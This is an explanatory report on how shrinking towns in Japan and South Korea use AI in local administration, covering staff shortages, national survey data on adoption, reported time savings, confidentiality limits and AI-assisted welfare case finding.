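# AI in the Public Administration of Depopulating Towns in Japan and South Korea

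## Why are shrinking towns in Japan and South Korea short of officials?

Japan and South Korea have some of the lowest birth rates in the world, and for decades young people in both countries have been leaving the countryside for a few large cities. Local governments in the places they leave still have to register births and deaths, tax property, pay benefits and mend roads, and many struggle to find staff. Both national governments now promote artificial intelligence (AI) as part of the solution. Town halls use it to transcribe meetings, read handwritten forms, answer residents' questions and draft documents. The same offices also prepare budgets, long-term plans and decisions about individual people, so using AI there may affect who governs a shrinking town as well as how its paperwork gets done.

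A municipality, the lowest tier of local government, is a city, town or village in Japan and a city, county or autonomous district in South Korea. Each country's interior ministry oversees its municipalities (the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in Japan and the Ministry of the Interior and Safety in South Korea). Japanese municipalities can be much smaller than South Korean ones. A Japanese village of a few hundred people can have its own mayor and assembly, while small towns and townships in South Korea are branch districts of a county. Even the smallest county, the shrinking island of Ulleung, has about 9,000 residents. A place of under 5,000 people therefore often has its own government in Japan but is normally run by a county branch office in South Korea.

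### What a municipality does and who decides

National law sets most of the work these towns must do. In Japan, municipalities must run twenty kinds of task on software that meets a common national standard. Ishikawa, an interior ministry official, lists them in a slide deck for local governments, 石川 (2026), *AIの利活用を含む自治体DXについて*. They include the resident and family registers, the electoral roll, four local taxes, school enrolment, child allowances, disability welfare, long-term care insurance, national health insurance and public assistance (which prefectures handle for most towns and villages). Municipalities also manage roads, water, waste and primary schools. South Korean municipalities have similar duties in registration, tax, welfare and roads, but provincial education offices run the schools.

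Local governments' duties keep growing, and a town can have more work even after losing a third of its people. Recent Japanese laws call for local plans on children, dementia, food waste and plastics recycling. Ishikawa's slides also list tasks that depopulation itself creates, such as dealing with empty houses, failing bus routes and elderly residents with no shop left nearby.

Voters in both countries elect a head (a mayor, or a county governor in South Korean counties) and, separately, an assembly. The head drafts the budget, proposes most ordinances and issues official decisions in his or her name. The assembly passes, amends or rejects ordinances and budgets. Appointed staff gather the facts, write the drafts, recommend an outcome and carry out the decision.

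This arrangement produces two kinds of decision. An administrative disposition is a binding official decision about a particular person or firm, such as granting a family its child allowance or refusing a building permit. A collective decision, such as an annual budget, an ordinance on water charges or a ten-year plan that closes one of two schools, binds the whole community. Either kind may involve discretion, meaning that the law lets an official choose between several decisions. Officials have almost no discretion over a child allowance, because the child's age and the household's circumstances determine the decision, but they have a lot over how many hours of home help to give a disabled resident.

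Formal authority is the legal right to decide, and real authority is actual control over the decision. A mayor who signs two hundred benefit decisions in an afternoon has formal authority over all of them. If she has never sent back a recommendation from the welfare section, the section has most of the real authority.

Japan's interior ministry makes a related distinction in a 2026 set of slides on AI in local government, which opens with the summary of an earlier working group report, *自治体におけるAIの利用に関するワーキンググループ報告書（概要）* (2025). One slide uses an analysis of the working hours of 390 staff in Izumiōtsu, a slowly shrinking city of about 70,000 near Osaka. It separates the exercise of a legal power, and work close to it, from the routine work that supports it. For example, before the health insurance section can approve a payment, someone has to receive the application, type it in, check it,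 extract data and produce the forms. The distinction is useful for planning automation, but it isn't clean, because whoever checks the application and extracts the data decides which facts the approving official sees.

### How fast the towns are emptying

Japan had 126.15 million people in 2020. Ishikawa cites an official projection of about 104.7 million in 2050, a fall of 17%, with the working-age share dropping about seven points to 52.9%. As the population falls, very small municipalities become more common. At the start of 2024, 532 of Japan's 1,741 municipalities, about three in ten, had 10,000 residents or fewer. By 2050 the share below 10,000 should pass 40%.

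In October 2021 South Korea's interior ministry designated 89 of the country's 226 municipalities as depopulation areas. It chose them using an index of eight indicators, including population change, net migration of young people, births, ageing and the municipality's own revenue. Designated municipalities have access to a dedicated national fund. The ministry draws up the list every five years, so it is due for renewal in 2026.

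South Korean newspapers more often quote a different and much simpler number, the "local extinction" index, which a researcher at the state-funded Korea Employment Information Service developed from an earlier Japanese idea:

index = women aged 20 to 39 ÷ residents aged 65 and over

An index value below 0.5 puts a place "at risk" of extinction, and a value below 0.2 puts it at high risk. In spring 2024, women aged 20 to 39 made up about 11.3% of Busan's population and people aged 65 and over about 23.0%, giving an index of 11.3 ÷ 23.0 = 0.49. Busan, a shrinking port city of about 3.3 million, became the first of South Korea's metropolitan cities to fall into the at-risk group. A rural county with 1,200 women aged 20 to 39 and 10,000 residents aged 65 and over would score 0.12, which is high risk.

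The Busan result shows the index's limits. The index uses young women as a proxy for future births and includes no data on jobs, migration or public services. It also falls when older residents live longer, which is not a sign of extinction. It is at best a rough guide to staffing, since a city of 3.3 million at 0.49 has a pool of job applicants that a county at 0.12 lacks.

### What the recruitment figures show

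Japan's interior ministry surveys recruitment exams every year, and prefectures republish its tables. The figures below come from the fiscal 2024 table from Saitama Prefecture (埼玉県), *競争試験における受験者数、合格者数、採用者数、競争率（令和６年度）*, and a five-year series from Gunma Prefecture (群馬県), *競争試験における男女別の受験者数、合格者数、採用者数の推移*. Both cover the whole country. The ratios of test-takers to hires are calculated from these figures.

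| | Sat the exam, fiscal 2020 | Hired | Sat per hire | Sat the exam, fiscal 2024 | Hired | Sat per hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns and villages | 32,241 | 5,377 | 6.0 | 27,866 | 5,949 | 4.7 |
| Cities and Tokyo wards | 293,529 | 34,138 | 8.6 | 247,054 | 40,085 | 6.2 |

Towns and villages have fewer candidates to choose from than cities do, and the number is falling, though it is falling faster in the cities. The official competition ratio is the number of people who take the recruitment exam for each person who passes. For all local governments together, it fell from 12.6 in fiscal 2003 to 8.2 in fiscal 2012, according to *過去１０年間の競争試験における受験者数、合格者数、競争率の推移*, a ten-year series from Japan's interior ministry (総務省). By fiscal 2023 it was 4.6, according to a later series in 群馬県's *競争試験の状況*. Part of the drop is because local governments now pass many more people than they did twenty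 years ago. For towns and villages, the ratio was 3.8 in fiscal 2024, and nearly one in five of those who passed did not end up in the job.

The average of 3.8 does not show how few people apply for some posts. Miki, a shrinking city of about 75,000 in Hyōgo Prefecture, lists its results by post in *令和６年度（令和７年４月採用）正規職員採用試験実績*. For graduate clerical jobs starting in April 2025, it had 39 applicants and passed six. It opened five calls for civil engineers between July 2024 and January 2025, but only three people applied. One took the exam and passed. Some smaller municipalities have given up on having engineers. The minutes of an expert panel in 自治総合センター's *２１世紀地方自治制度についての調査研究会報告書（令和７年度）* (2026) record one member's shock at learning that some municipalities have no technical staff. A law scholar on the panel points out that water supply is by default a municipal job in Japan and that about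 half of the country's water utilities serve 30,000 people or fewer.

Small towns also have few IT staff. Ishikawa counts 189 municipalities of up to 50,000 people with at most one person in charge of digital work. Of the 532 smallest, seven have nobody and 138 have one person. A Japanese village of 3,000 typically has several dozen general staff in total, who must cover the same statutory duties as a city hall with thousands.

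Japan's interior ministry (総務省) counted 78,760 ordinary resignations from local governments of every kind in fiscal 2024, up 3.5% on the year before, in its *退職状況等調査結果のポイント*. This total is a poor measure of how many young officials are leaving. It includes 18,452 people who were 60 years old, in a period when Japan is raising the retirement age in steps, and another 9,113 who left under arrangements that mostly carry their service over to another public body. Without the 60-year-olds, resignations rose by about 4%, a real but modest increase.

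The evidence on young staff is starker in South Korea, where the number of public servants who quit within five years of joining roughly doubled between 2019 and 2023, from under 7,000 to more than 13,000 a year. Those figures include national as well as local officials. Entry-level local posts still drew about ten applicants each in 2024. This ratio is not comparable with the Japanese ones, because South Korea counts everyone who applies for each advertised post, while Japan counts the people who sit the exam for each person who passes. As in Japan, the average covers both large cities and remote counties. It also does not show shortages of specialists such as veterinary officers, whose posts provinces have repeatedly failed to fill.

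The best recent source on how officials in small Japanese municipalities experience the shortage is a survey by 地方自治総合研究所, a research institute for local government, *小規模自治体における事務負担の現状把握と改善策に関するアンケート集計結果* (2026). Of the 290 towns and villages surveyed, 60 answered, compared with 195 for a similar survey in 2017. The institute suspects that survey fatigue explains part of the drop, and one respondent wrote that such questionnaires are themselves a burden. Sixty replies are too few to generalise from, and the towns that replied may be the more aggrieved. Responding towns report holding recruitment exams more often, dropping the specialist paper, or running one exam jointly with their neighbours. One asks nearby towns for the names of candidates who failed their second round, in case any want to try again. Another respondent complains that nobody with a technical qualification sits the exam.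 A respondent from a depopulated part of Iwate Prefecture describes a spiral in which capable colleagues absorb the work of the less capable until they drop out themselves.

The same towns see advantages in being small. Staff know most residents by sight, and a question can reach the mayor the same day. A village can skip some of the checking and coordination that a city needs.

### Is "shortage" the right word?

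Small municipalities today lack particular kinds of staff, above all engineers and IT workers. They also lack spare capacity, because each official covers so many duties that one departure can leave a function without anyone who understands it. But town halls are not losing staff across the board. Towns and villages hired 11% more people through exams in fiscal 2024 than in fiscal 2020. In Miyazaki, a shrinking prefecture of about a million people, the municipalities and their joint bodies had 10,876 staff in April 2024, 0.9% more than a year earlier, according to the prefecture's *令和6年地方公務員給与実態調査 令和6年地方公共団体定員管理調査 結果の概要について*.

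Later, Japan's town halls will also simply have too few young people to recruit. The largest group of local officials belongs to the second baby-boom generation, born in the early 1970s, when Japan had about 2.1 million births a year. They will retire around 2040. By then, Ishikawa notes, the generation in its early twenties, from which town halls recruit, will be about a third as large.

In March 2026, however, Japan's economy ministry estimated that the country as a whole would have no large labour shortage in 2040 and might have about 4.4 million too many clerical workers. Japan's interior ministry reproduces the estimate in its slides on AI. Such a surplus ought to end town halls' staff shortages, since much of their work is clerical.

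The economy ministry's projected surplus of 4.4 million people assumes that AI and robots spread and that workers retrain. According to a companion estimate, AI could take over 55% of clerical work. These people would be spare because employers had bought software, so a village could not treat hiring them as an alternative to buying it. If adoption is slow, much of the surplus will not appear.

Location matters as much. National totals count office workers wherever they live, but a clerk laid off in Tokyo who has a mortgage and a working spouse will not apply for a job in a mountain village on a rural public salary. Osaka City, by contrast, has about 2.8 million people, is not losing population and has no trouble recruiting, according to the panel minutes. The kind of worker matters too. Miki already has more clerical candidates than it wants, and more of them would not give it a civil engineer.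 A small government also cannot shrink in proportion to its population. It needs someone who understands property tax whether it has 3,000 taxpayers or 30,000, unless it merges or hands the duty to a neighbour or the prefecture.

Towns could still benefit if private firms shed clerks in regional cities within commuting distance, as projected. Clerical posts should then be easier to fill in the late 2030s than they are now, and the recruitment figures would show it.

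Office AI most readily handles drafting, summarising and data entry, tasks that belong to the posts that are easiest to fill. It cannot physically inspect a bridge, but it can still help in a village where the same person writes the minutes and inspects the bridge, because an hour saved on one task can go to the other. Japan's interior ministry also expects generative AI to make up for specialists a municipality lacks and for the know-how lost when veteran officials retire. But a town with no engineer has nobody to notice when the AI gets the engineering wrong.

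### The kinds of AI

Conventional AI covers rule-based and machine-learning systems that match, classify or predict. Generative AI produces text, images or code in response to instructions. An AI agent takes actions in other computer systems to reach a goal. A workflow agent follows steps fixed in advance, while an autonomous agent chooses its own. The first three examples below are real cases from Ishikawa's slides. The two agent examples are invented because his own, an agent that picks products for customers and sends them sales emails, comes from a private company.

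| Type | Town-hall example | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional AI, rule-based | Matches children to nursery places under the city's written priority rules | Saitama City, about 1.35 million, growing |
| Conventional AI, machine learning | Marks areas where water pipes are probably leaking, from satellite data | Toyota City, about 415,000, slowly shrinking |
| Generative AI | Condenses the transcript of a meeting into a summary | Tōbetsu, Hokkaidō, about 15,000, shrinking |
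| Workflow agent | Takes a notice of moving house and updates the resident register, health insurance and school enrolment in a set order | Hypothetical |
| Autonomous agent | Receives the goal "find every household entitled to the heating subsidy", decides which records to search, and files the applications | Hypothetical |

The types mix in practice. In Tōbetsu a conventional speech-recognition tool makes the transcript before the generative one shortens it.

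A small town seldom builds any of this itself and is more likely to join a shared platform, an AI service that a central, regional or joint body provides to many municipalities. Thirty-nine municipalities in Aichi, a slowly shrinking prefecture of about 7.5 million people, share one chatbot for questions about moving house, pregnancy and childbirth. The prefecture wrote the basic answers, and each municipality adapts them. Japan's Digital Agency built Gennai, a generative AI service for government staff. From about October 2026 to September 2027, municipalities can take part in a trial that lets them search some of the data behind it.

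## How much office work does AI do in town halls now?

Japan has unusually complete figures on how far these tools have spread. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) surveys every prefecture and municipality about AI each year. All 1,788 answered the latest survey, which covers the situation as of 31 October 2025 and was published in April 2026. The survey has run since fiscal 2018, according to the ministry's English notice, *Publication of the Results of the FY2025 Survey* (2026).

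### How many municipalities have it

The table shows the share of local governments that had introduced generative AI. The earlier figures come from 総務省's 2023 and 2024 rounds. Designated cities are 20 large cities that hold many of a prefecture's powers.

| | December 2023 | December 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectures (47) | 51.1% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Designated cities (20) | 40.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
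| Other municipalities (1,721) | 9.4% (162) | 29.9% (514) | 45.6% (785) |

Every small town is in the bottom row. The number of users in that row grew by 352 in 2024 and by 271 in the first ten months of 2025, a steady pace of about 29 and then 27 a month.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) also describes about 88% of the municipalities in that row as working towards generative AI. This is generous, because the figure includes municipalities that have no plan to introduce it but where somebody, perhaps only in one section, is considering it. Without them, the share is 73%. Still, the share that had never considered generative AI, or had considered and dropped it, fell from 30% in December 2024 to about 12%.

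Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) counts an AI service only if the municipality keeps using it and has either paid for it under a contract or adopted it as office-wide policy. An official trying a chatbot on her own initiative does not count. But a town hall where two people use the tool once a week counts the same as one where everybody uses it daily.

The bottom row covers everything from villages of a few hundred people to Nerima, a growing Tokyo ward of about 746,000, and the published results do not break it down by population. The population table in 石川's slides allows a rough minimum for smaller places. Apart from the designated cities, 497 municipalities have more than 50,000 people. Even if all 497 use generative AI, the other 288 users must be among the 1,224 municipalities of up to 50,000, or 24% of them. If none of the larger ones used it, the share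 would be 64%. The actual share is probably nearer 24%, since large cities have generally adopted AI first.

The same arithmetic gives no minimum for AI use among the 532 municipalities of 10,000 people or fewer, so these figures don't show how common it is there. Some of them certainly use it. Nishiawakura, a shrinking village of about 1,300 in Okayama Prefecture, has used generative AI to process residents' workshop comments, according to 総務省's slides.

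Jiji Press' *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that 74% of Japan's local governments were "using AI in some form" in October 2025. This seems to come from the companion report on conventional AI, 総務省's *自治体におけるAI・RPA活用促進（令和７年度）* (2026), in which 1,322 of the 1,788 bodies had introduced conventional AI, generative AI or robotic process automation (RPA), which is software that repeats a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes. RPA is not normally considered AI, and 48 of the 1,322 had only RPA. Excluding them leaves 1,274 bodies, or 71%.

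The generative AI results contain an almost identical total, 1,323, but this includes bodies that were testing generative AI or planning to introduce it, as well as those that had introduced it. Only 852 of the 1,788 bodies (48%) had introduced it.

Conventional AI is still more common than generative AI in the bottom row, at 62%. The most widespread tool is speech recognition, mainly for transcribing meetings, followed by character recognition for reading handwritten forms. Some tools are also being reclassified from conventional to generative AI. Yamagata, a shrinking prefecture of about a million people, reported a conventional transcription tool in 2024 and no conventional AI in 2025. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) thinks this is because the tool had gained a summarising function, so the prefecture now reports it as generative AI. Some of the growth in generative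 AI may therefore come from existing software that added a generative feature.

### What officials use it for

Most of the common uses are drafting and summarising. These are the number of responses for some of the main ones:

| Use of generative AI | December 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting speeches and greetings | 875 | 1,292 |
| Summarising minutes | 755 | 1,131 |
| Drafting e-mails | 635 | 1,052 |
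| Drafting replies to questions from residents and others | 455 | 848 |
| Writing macros and other simple code | 541 | 799 |
| Translating | 434 | 669 |
| Drafting procurement specifications | 314 | 636 |

These figures count responses, not municipalities. The 1,292 responses for speeches exceed the 1,244 bodies that answered this part of the 2025 survey, presumably because a body with two AI services could report the same use twice. The respondents also include prefectures, and places that were still testing generative AI or only planning to introduce it.

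Speeches are a natural first task for AI in town halls because the wording is conventional and a mistake does little harm. Japanese mayors and senior officials give greetings at school ceremonies, festivals and fire-brigade parades, and their staff write the text.

Officials seem to be shifting their use of AI, though, from ceremonial text such as speeches to text with practical consequences. The number of responding bodies rose by 38% between the two surveys, so a use that grew by about 40% became hardly more common among them. Use for speeches grew by 48%, while use for replies to residents and others grew by 86% and use for procurement specifications doubled. Use for draft assembly answers, plans and bylaws also grew by 80% or more.

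Most municipalities use the software without customising it. Responses about uncustomised services outnumbered those about customised ones by 1,353 to 390. The usual way to customise is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches the municipality's own documents, most commonly manuals and assembly minutes, for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Without RAG, a general model can write a polite e-mail but is unlikely to give correct local details, such as what the town charges for collecting a sofa. Tōbetsu, the shrinking Hokkaidō town of about 15,000 that uses AI for its minutes, has also tried RAG on town information.

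Confidentiality rules narrow the uses further. Japanese local governments sort information into classes by sensitivity, and 853 of them have guidelines on which classes staff may enter into generative AI. Of these, 654 allow the lowest class, which does not count as confidential, 293 allow the next class up, and 59 and 49 allow the two classes that include residents' personal information. So in most places with guidelines, an official may ask AI to draft a notice about a new bus timetable but not a letter about a named resident's tax arrears. About a fifth of the local governments that had introduced generative AI had not finished writing any guidelines.

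Some tools answer residents directly. Kobe, a shrinking city of about 1.5 million, is testing a system that uses a set of standard questions and answers to respond to phone calls about tax, according to 総務省's *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026). The system transfers callers to an official when it cannot answer. Very few local governments use AI agents, and most of those that do are running trials.

### How much time it saves

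総務省 publishes examples of savings with the population of each place. This selection mixes generative and conventional AI.

| Place | Population | Work | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasu, Shiga | 51,000, roughly stable | Writing greetings and e-mails (generative) | 190 hours a month cut to 51 |
| Nisshin, Aichi | 94,000, growing | Writing macros (generative) | About 4,250 hours in total, expected |
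| Narashino, Chiba | 175,000, roughly stable | Analysing data (generative) | 103 hours in a two-month trial |
| Nagayo, Nagasaki | 39,000, shrinking | Transcribing meetings (conventional) | 5,770 hours a year, or 57.7% |
| Sagae, Yamagata | 39,000, shrinking | Matching tax payments to bills (conventional) | 1,200 hours a year, or 60% |
| Itami, Hyōgo | 200,000, roughly stable | Answering residents' questions (conventional) | 1,930 hours a year, or 30% |

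The Yasu case is the one most likely to be quoted, but the summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) misstates the saving as 51 hours a month. The saving is 139 hours, and 51 is the number of hours the work still takes. The time saved is a little less than one full-time official works in a month, which is useful but small for a city hall with hundreds of staff.

These figures are all self-reported, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) does not describe any independent check. The ministry says it chose the generative AI cases partly because their savings were large, so they are closer to the best results than to typical ones. The previous year's results included a case where AI image generation cut the time spent on posters and flyers by 97%. The ministry dropped that category this year because no municipality reported a sufficient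 effect.

Some of the numbers look like estimates rather than measurements. If 5,770 hours is 57.7% of the time Nagayo spent on minutes, the town previously spent exactly 10,000 hours a year on them. That total is suspiciously round, and it equals more than five people working full time on minutes in a town of 39,000. Sagae's figures imply a starting point of exactly 2,000 hours. About five months of each annual saving from conventional AI is also a forecast, because the figures run to March 2026 but the municipalities answered in October and November 2025.

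Itami's chatbot answered 55,306 questions, which works out to about two minutes of staff time saved per question. That is plausible for residents who would otherwise have phoned city hall, but too high for those who would have checked the website or not asked at all. Komae, a Tokyo suburb of 82,000 with a roughly stable population, may also overstate its saving. It reports that automated calls to people who have not filed or paid their residents' tax save 12,700 hours a year, but this may include calls that staff never had time to make. Those extra calls benefit the city because more people get a reminder, but they do not free staff for other work.

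It is also unclear whether the time saved relieves the staff shortage. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) asked how municipalities used it. The most common answers were improving internal processes (637 responses) and spending more time on residents (622), followed by reviewing existing programmes. Another 440 responses mentioned more leave, less overtime or similar benefits. The listed answers did not include leaving a post vacant, so the survey cannot show whether any town now manages with fewer people. Towns and villages were hiring more staff in the years when this software began to spread.

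### Why the smallest places lag

When asked about obstacles to generative AI in the 2024 survey, local governments most often named a lack of people to work on it. By October 2025, doubts about accuracy ranked first, lack of people second, and fear of leaking confidential information third. For conventional AI, lack of people still came first with 826 responses, ahead of cost (642) and uncertainty about the benefits (571). Some ordinary municipalities said they did not know where to start.

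Before a town hall can use AI properly, someone has to choose a product, read the contract, write the guidelines and teach colleagues. In many small towns, one person does all this along with every other digital task, including moving the town's core systems to the national standard. The towns and villages that replied to a 2026 survey by 地方自治総合研究所 found digital work more of a burden than its importance justified, and the institute suspects that the move to standard systems is largely responsible. Yet they also expected digitalisation to do more than any other measure to reduce their workload.

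Respondents' comments on AI vary widely. One had recently introduced an AI tool for office work and used it to write first drafts and look things up. In another town, staff write the outline of a document and AI turns it into prose. Elsewhere, using AI for minutes and simple documents is still only a wish, and one respondent says only that the town is behind. Asked what the town does to ease the work of staff, one respondent wrote that it has no skill, ideas or time to spare for improvements.

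The survey gives no AI adoption rate. Many towns did not reply, and they may well be further behind than those that did, since staff who are too busy to answer a questionnaire probably also lack the time to introduce new software.

Small offices find it harder to deal with doubts about AI's accuracy. A working group on AI in local government at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), which reported in July 2025, heard from municipalities that had avoided generative AI because of such doubts. It advised that a person should always check the output, and that how accurate the output must be should depend on its purpose. A translated notice for foreign residents is worth publishing with a warning that it may contain mistakes, because the alternative is often no translation. This advice is sensible for leaflets, but it does not help with technical work in a town that has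 no specialist to check the output.

The confidentiality rules tend to make cheap AI services less useful to towns. Under the security guidelines of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), a cloud service that users can join just by accepting standard terms may handle only the lowest class of information. Yet this was the most common kind of contract, with 741 responses, compared with 616 for individual contracts and other arrangements. The most common annual running cost was zero, although some of the bodies reporting zero did not yet know their costs. A town that uses a free service avoids a budget request but cannot use it for almost any of its casework.

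Many towns are also more cautious than the rules require. The working group found that fear of leaks tends to limit local governments' use of AI even where safeguards would permit more. It thought staff could enter personal information into generative AI with proper protection, and described one approach in which they remove names and other identifying details before asking for a summary. But this adds work, and the group noted that some residents and assembly members are uneasy about it.

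Whether an AI tool is worth its cost depends more on how much work a municipality has for it than on its price. Most conventional AI tools cost no more than two million yen a year to run. If a tool costs one million yen a year and an hour of an official's time costs 2,500 yen, the tool must save 400 hours a year to pay for itself. A city that spends 2,000 hours a year on meeting minutes could easily save that much, but a village that spends 300 hours could not, even if the software did all of the work. This is probably why small municipalities told the working group that they found the expense difficult to justify.

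Buying jointly would help, as would a free service from the national government, which the working group recommended. Joint use is still rare, at least for RPA, which only 52 municipalities in the bottom row shared in October 2025. However, more local governments are now training their staff. In 2025, training became the most common answer when they were asked how they were preparing people to use generative AI, whereas until 2024 the most common answer was that they were doing nothing.

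### South Korea

The evidence from South Korea is much thinner, and most of it does not show how many municipalities use AI. *Local governments spend $276,000 on AI subscriptions* (The Korea Times, 2025) reports that the 17 provincial and metropolitan governments spent 391.7 million won in about a year on ChatGPT and similar services. Jeju, an island province of about 670,000 people with a slightly falling population, spent the most, at 68.7 million won. The average was about 23 million won ($16,000), which does not buy many licences for a provincial government. These governments are the tier above the municipalities, so the figures do not cover the counties losing people. *2024년 공공부문 AI 도입현황 연구* (임, 김 and 안, 2025) covers AI adoption in 2024 across the public sector as a whole.

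A count of municipalities that have introduced AI would also be less informative in South Korea than in Japan, because an official in a remote county can now use generative AI without the county buying anything. The national government runs a shared AI platform that officials reach through the government's internal network. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026), in *공무원이 직접 만든 ‘AI 법령 비서’ 시범 개시*, describes one of the platform's newest services, an "AI law assistant" that opened for trial use on 14 July 2026 to all central and local officials. Officials type a legal question into a chat service, and the assistant answers using text it retrieves from a database of laws (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG).

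Three national bodies, including South Korea's interior ministry, were able to build the assistant in about a month because the platform already had the legal database and let officials make AI services without specialist developers. Its answers are for officials to review, not final legal judgements. For a county with no lawyer, this could be more useful than a speech-writing tool. A Japanese village without a lawyer would normally have to choose and set up its own service.

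Officials who have access to AI do not necessarily use it. Park (2026), in *The Multilevel Effects of Organizational and Individual Readiness*, surveyed officials in South Korean municipalities about how ready they and their organisations were for generative AI. Both kinds of readiness were associated with more current use and a stronger intention to use it later. Current use was more strongly linked to the organisation's readiness, and intention to the official's own. These are officials' own ratings from a single survey, so they cannot show that readiness causes use. Officials who already use AI a lot may rate their office as better prepared. If readiness does increase use, opening a national platform to everyone will increase it least in counties with nobody to organise training or set rules.

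In *AI Adoption and Its Characteristics in Korean Local Administration*, Lee and Eom (2026) used software to group descriptions of AI projects in local governments' innovation plans, which gave 15 topics in five clusters. Differences between regions came more from administrative factors than from technical infrastructure, and the same technology served different purposes in different places. National strategy only indirectly influenced which projects local governments chose. Because the plans describe intentions, some of these projects may never have been put into use.

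Residents' complaints and requests are one of the main targets for AI. *AI 시대, 지방행정의 역할에 대한 고찰*, by 황정윤 of the Korea Research Institute for Local Administration, reports that local governments are chronically short of staff and money and struggle with the volume. It lists automated complaint handling and help with documents among the uses that are growing. Gwangju in Gyeonggi Province, for example, uses AI to take residents' complaints about illegal parking and other matters (Smart City Korea, 2026). This is a growing city of about 400,000 near Seoul, not the much larger Gwangju in the south-west. It has also introduced an AI service for reviewing audits.

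Changnyeong, a shrinking county of about 56,000 people in South Gyeongsang Province, is closer to the places this technology is supposed to help. It is one of South Korea's 89 designated depopulation areas. In 2025 it launched a generative AI service that told residents where they could spend the national government's consumption coupons, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Changnyeong County Enhances Administrative Efficiency and Public Convenience with AI*. The county claims it was the first local government in the country to do so. It is also using more AI in its internal work, and planned to open an AI guide to county services on its website and on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, in the second half of 2026.

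Both of Changnyeong's public services give information, and officials still do the casework. The services could still help the county's many elderly residents, for whom a trip to the office may take half a day, if those residents use KakaoTalk. This kind of guide can also answer questions at night, when a South Korean county office otherwise relies on officials taking turns on duty.

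## What part does AI play in welfare decisions?

AI now does part of the work that leads up to welfare decisions, such as who receives public assistance or whether a child can safely stay at home. It helps officials learn who needs help, record what people tell them, judge how urgent each case is and, where places are short, choose between applicants.

In early 2025 a study group at 総務省, Japan's interior ministry, questioned public bodies that use AI to support or replace human judgement. The group's interim report, *行政通則法的観点からのAI利活用調査研究会 中間整理* (2025), found that none of them used AI directly in an administrative disposition or was considering doing so. Officials used the AI's output only as reference material.

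Whether AI produces a summary of an interview or a list assigning thousands of children to nurseries, the output is reference material until an official approves it. The official can correct the summary in a few minutes, but redoing the list by hand would take one person most of a year.

### Counselling records

In Ibaraki, a shrinking prefecture of about 2.8 million people, welfare counsellors use generative AI to help write up interviews and home visits. During the conversation, the AI can also use information about the person to suggest benefits, services and agencies. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the scheme in slides for a July 2026 study group on AI in local government, and lists more time for counsellors to listen as one advantage.

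Chiba, a prefecture with a roughly stable population of about 6.3 million, bought a similar system jointly with eight of its cities. Residents tell a chatbot what they need, and it directs them to the right welfare counter. At the counter, software transcribes the conversation and masks personal details. An official then checks whether the text may go into the generative AI, which summarises it for the record. The time spent writing each record fell by 22.1% on average.

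A small town could use this kind of system if a prefecture or a larger neighbour bought it, but it would save little time. If a record takes an hour to write, a town that holds 150 interviews a year would save about 33 hours. Masking also protects people less in small towns. Software can remove a name and address, but in a village of 1,000 people, a remark about the father's accident at the sawmill still identifies the family.

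The official in charge of a case still makes the decision, but may rely on an AI-written summary. If the summary leaves out that an elderly woman can no longer manage her stairs, the counsellor who met her may notice, but a manager who only reads the file will not. AI suggestions of benefits and services are harder to check than summaries, because they are most useful to counsellors who do not know all the available schemes and so are the least likely to notice a missing one.

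Tokyo, which has about 14 million people and is growing, is developing a search assistant for public assistance caseworkers, who will be able to ask it questions in ordinary words. It will find and summarise the relevant laws, notices and past cases, and point out other benefits the caseworkers may have overlooked. Tokyo plans to offer it to its municipalities through a shared platform. Most small towns elsewhere in Japan have no use for their own version, because their prefecture decides public assistance cases for them. A pilot in Kobe, a shrinking city of about 1.5 million, will test AI at several stages of a public assistance application.

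### Finding people in hardship

Counselling records only help people who have already come forward, but South Korea also has a national system for finding those who have not. South Korea created it after a mother and her two daughters took their own lives in February 2014 in Songpa, a slowly shrinking district of Seoul with about 650,000 people. The family had fallen into poverty and was receiving no public support.

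Since December 2015, South Korea's Ministry of Health and Welfare has combined records from many organisations to look for households in trouble. By 2024 it was using 47 kinds of data, including electricity, gas and water cut-offs, unpaid health insurance contributions and rent arrears. A statistical model estimates who is most at risk, and every two months the ministry sends the names to municipalities. Officials in the local neighbourhood, town or township office then phone or visit those people.

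In the early 2020s the system flagged more than a million people a year. Roughly half of them received some kind of help, but much of it came from charities or as vouchers and discounts on bills. Only a few in every hundred began to receive the basic livelihood benefit, the main cash support for poor households. This low share could mean that the model raises many false alarms, or that strict income and asset rules exclude poor people it finds, a problem better software would not fix.

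Two well-known failures happened after the data had shown signs of trouble. In August 2022 a mother and two adult daughters, who were ill and in debt, died in Suwon, a city of about 1.2 million with a roughly stable population. They had not paid health insurance contributions for 16 months, and their names had reached Hwaseong, the fast-growing neighbouring city where they were registered. An official visited the registered address but found that they did not live there. In September 2023 a woman in her forties was found dead in Jeonju, a shrinking city of about 640,000. The system had flagged her too, but her registered address lacked a flat number, and the visiting official could not find her.

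After the Suwon deaths, the government added more kinds of data to the system. This can help people the model would otherwise miss, but it also gives the same officials more names to follow up. Up-to-date addresses and phone numbers would have been more useful for finding the two families than a better risk score, which would not have helped.

In 2024 the ministry began using AI to make the initial phone calls. People on the list get a text message and then an automated call with questions about their difficulties. Officials use the answers to decide whom to counsel in depth or visit. This saves them from making thousands of routine calls, but the people in most trouble may be the hardest to reach by phone, since unpaid phone bills are a warning sign. People who don't answer therefore need a visit at least as much as those whose answers are worrying.

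Many South Korean municipalities also use AI to check on older people who live alone. Haeundae, a slowly shrinking district of Busan with about 380,000 people, was an early user of a service from the internet company Naver. The software phones residents regularly, asks about their meals, sleep and health, and alerts officials if someone does not answer or reports a problem. A county could adopt such a service quickly because the supplier runs it. But the county still needs someone to visit the resident after an alert, and in a remote township the nearest official may be half an hour's drive away.

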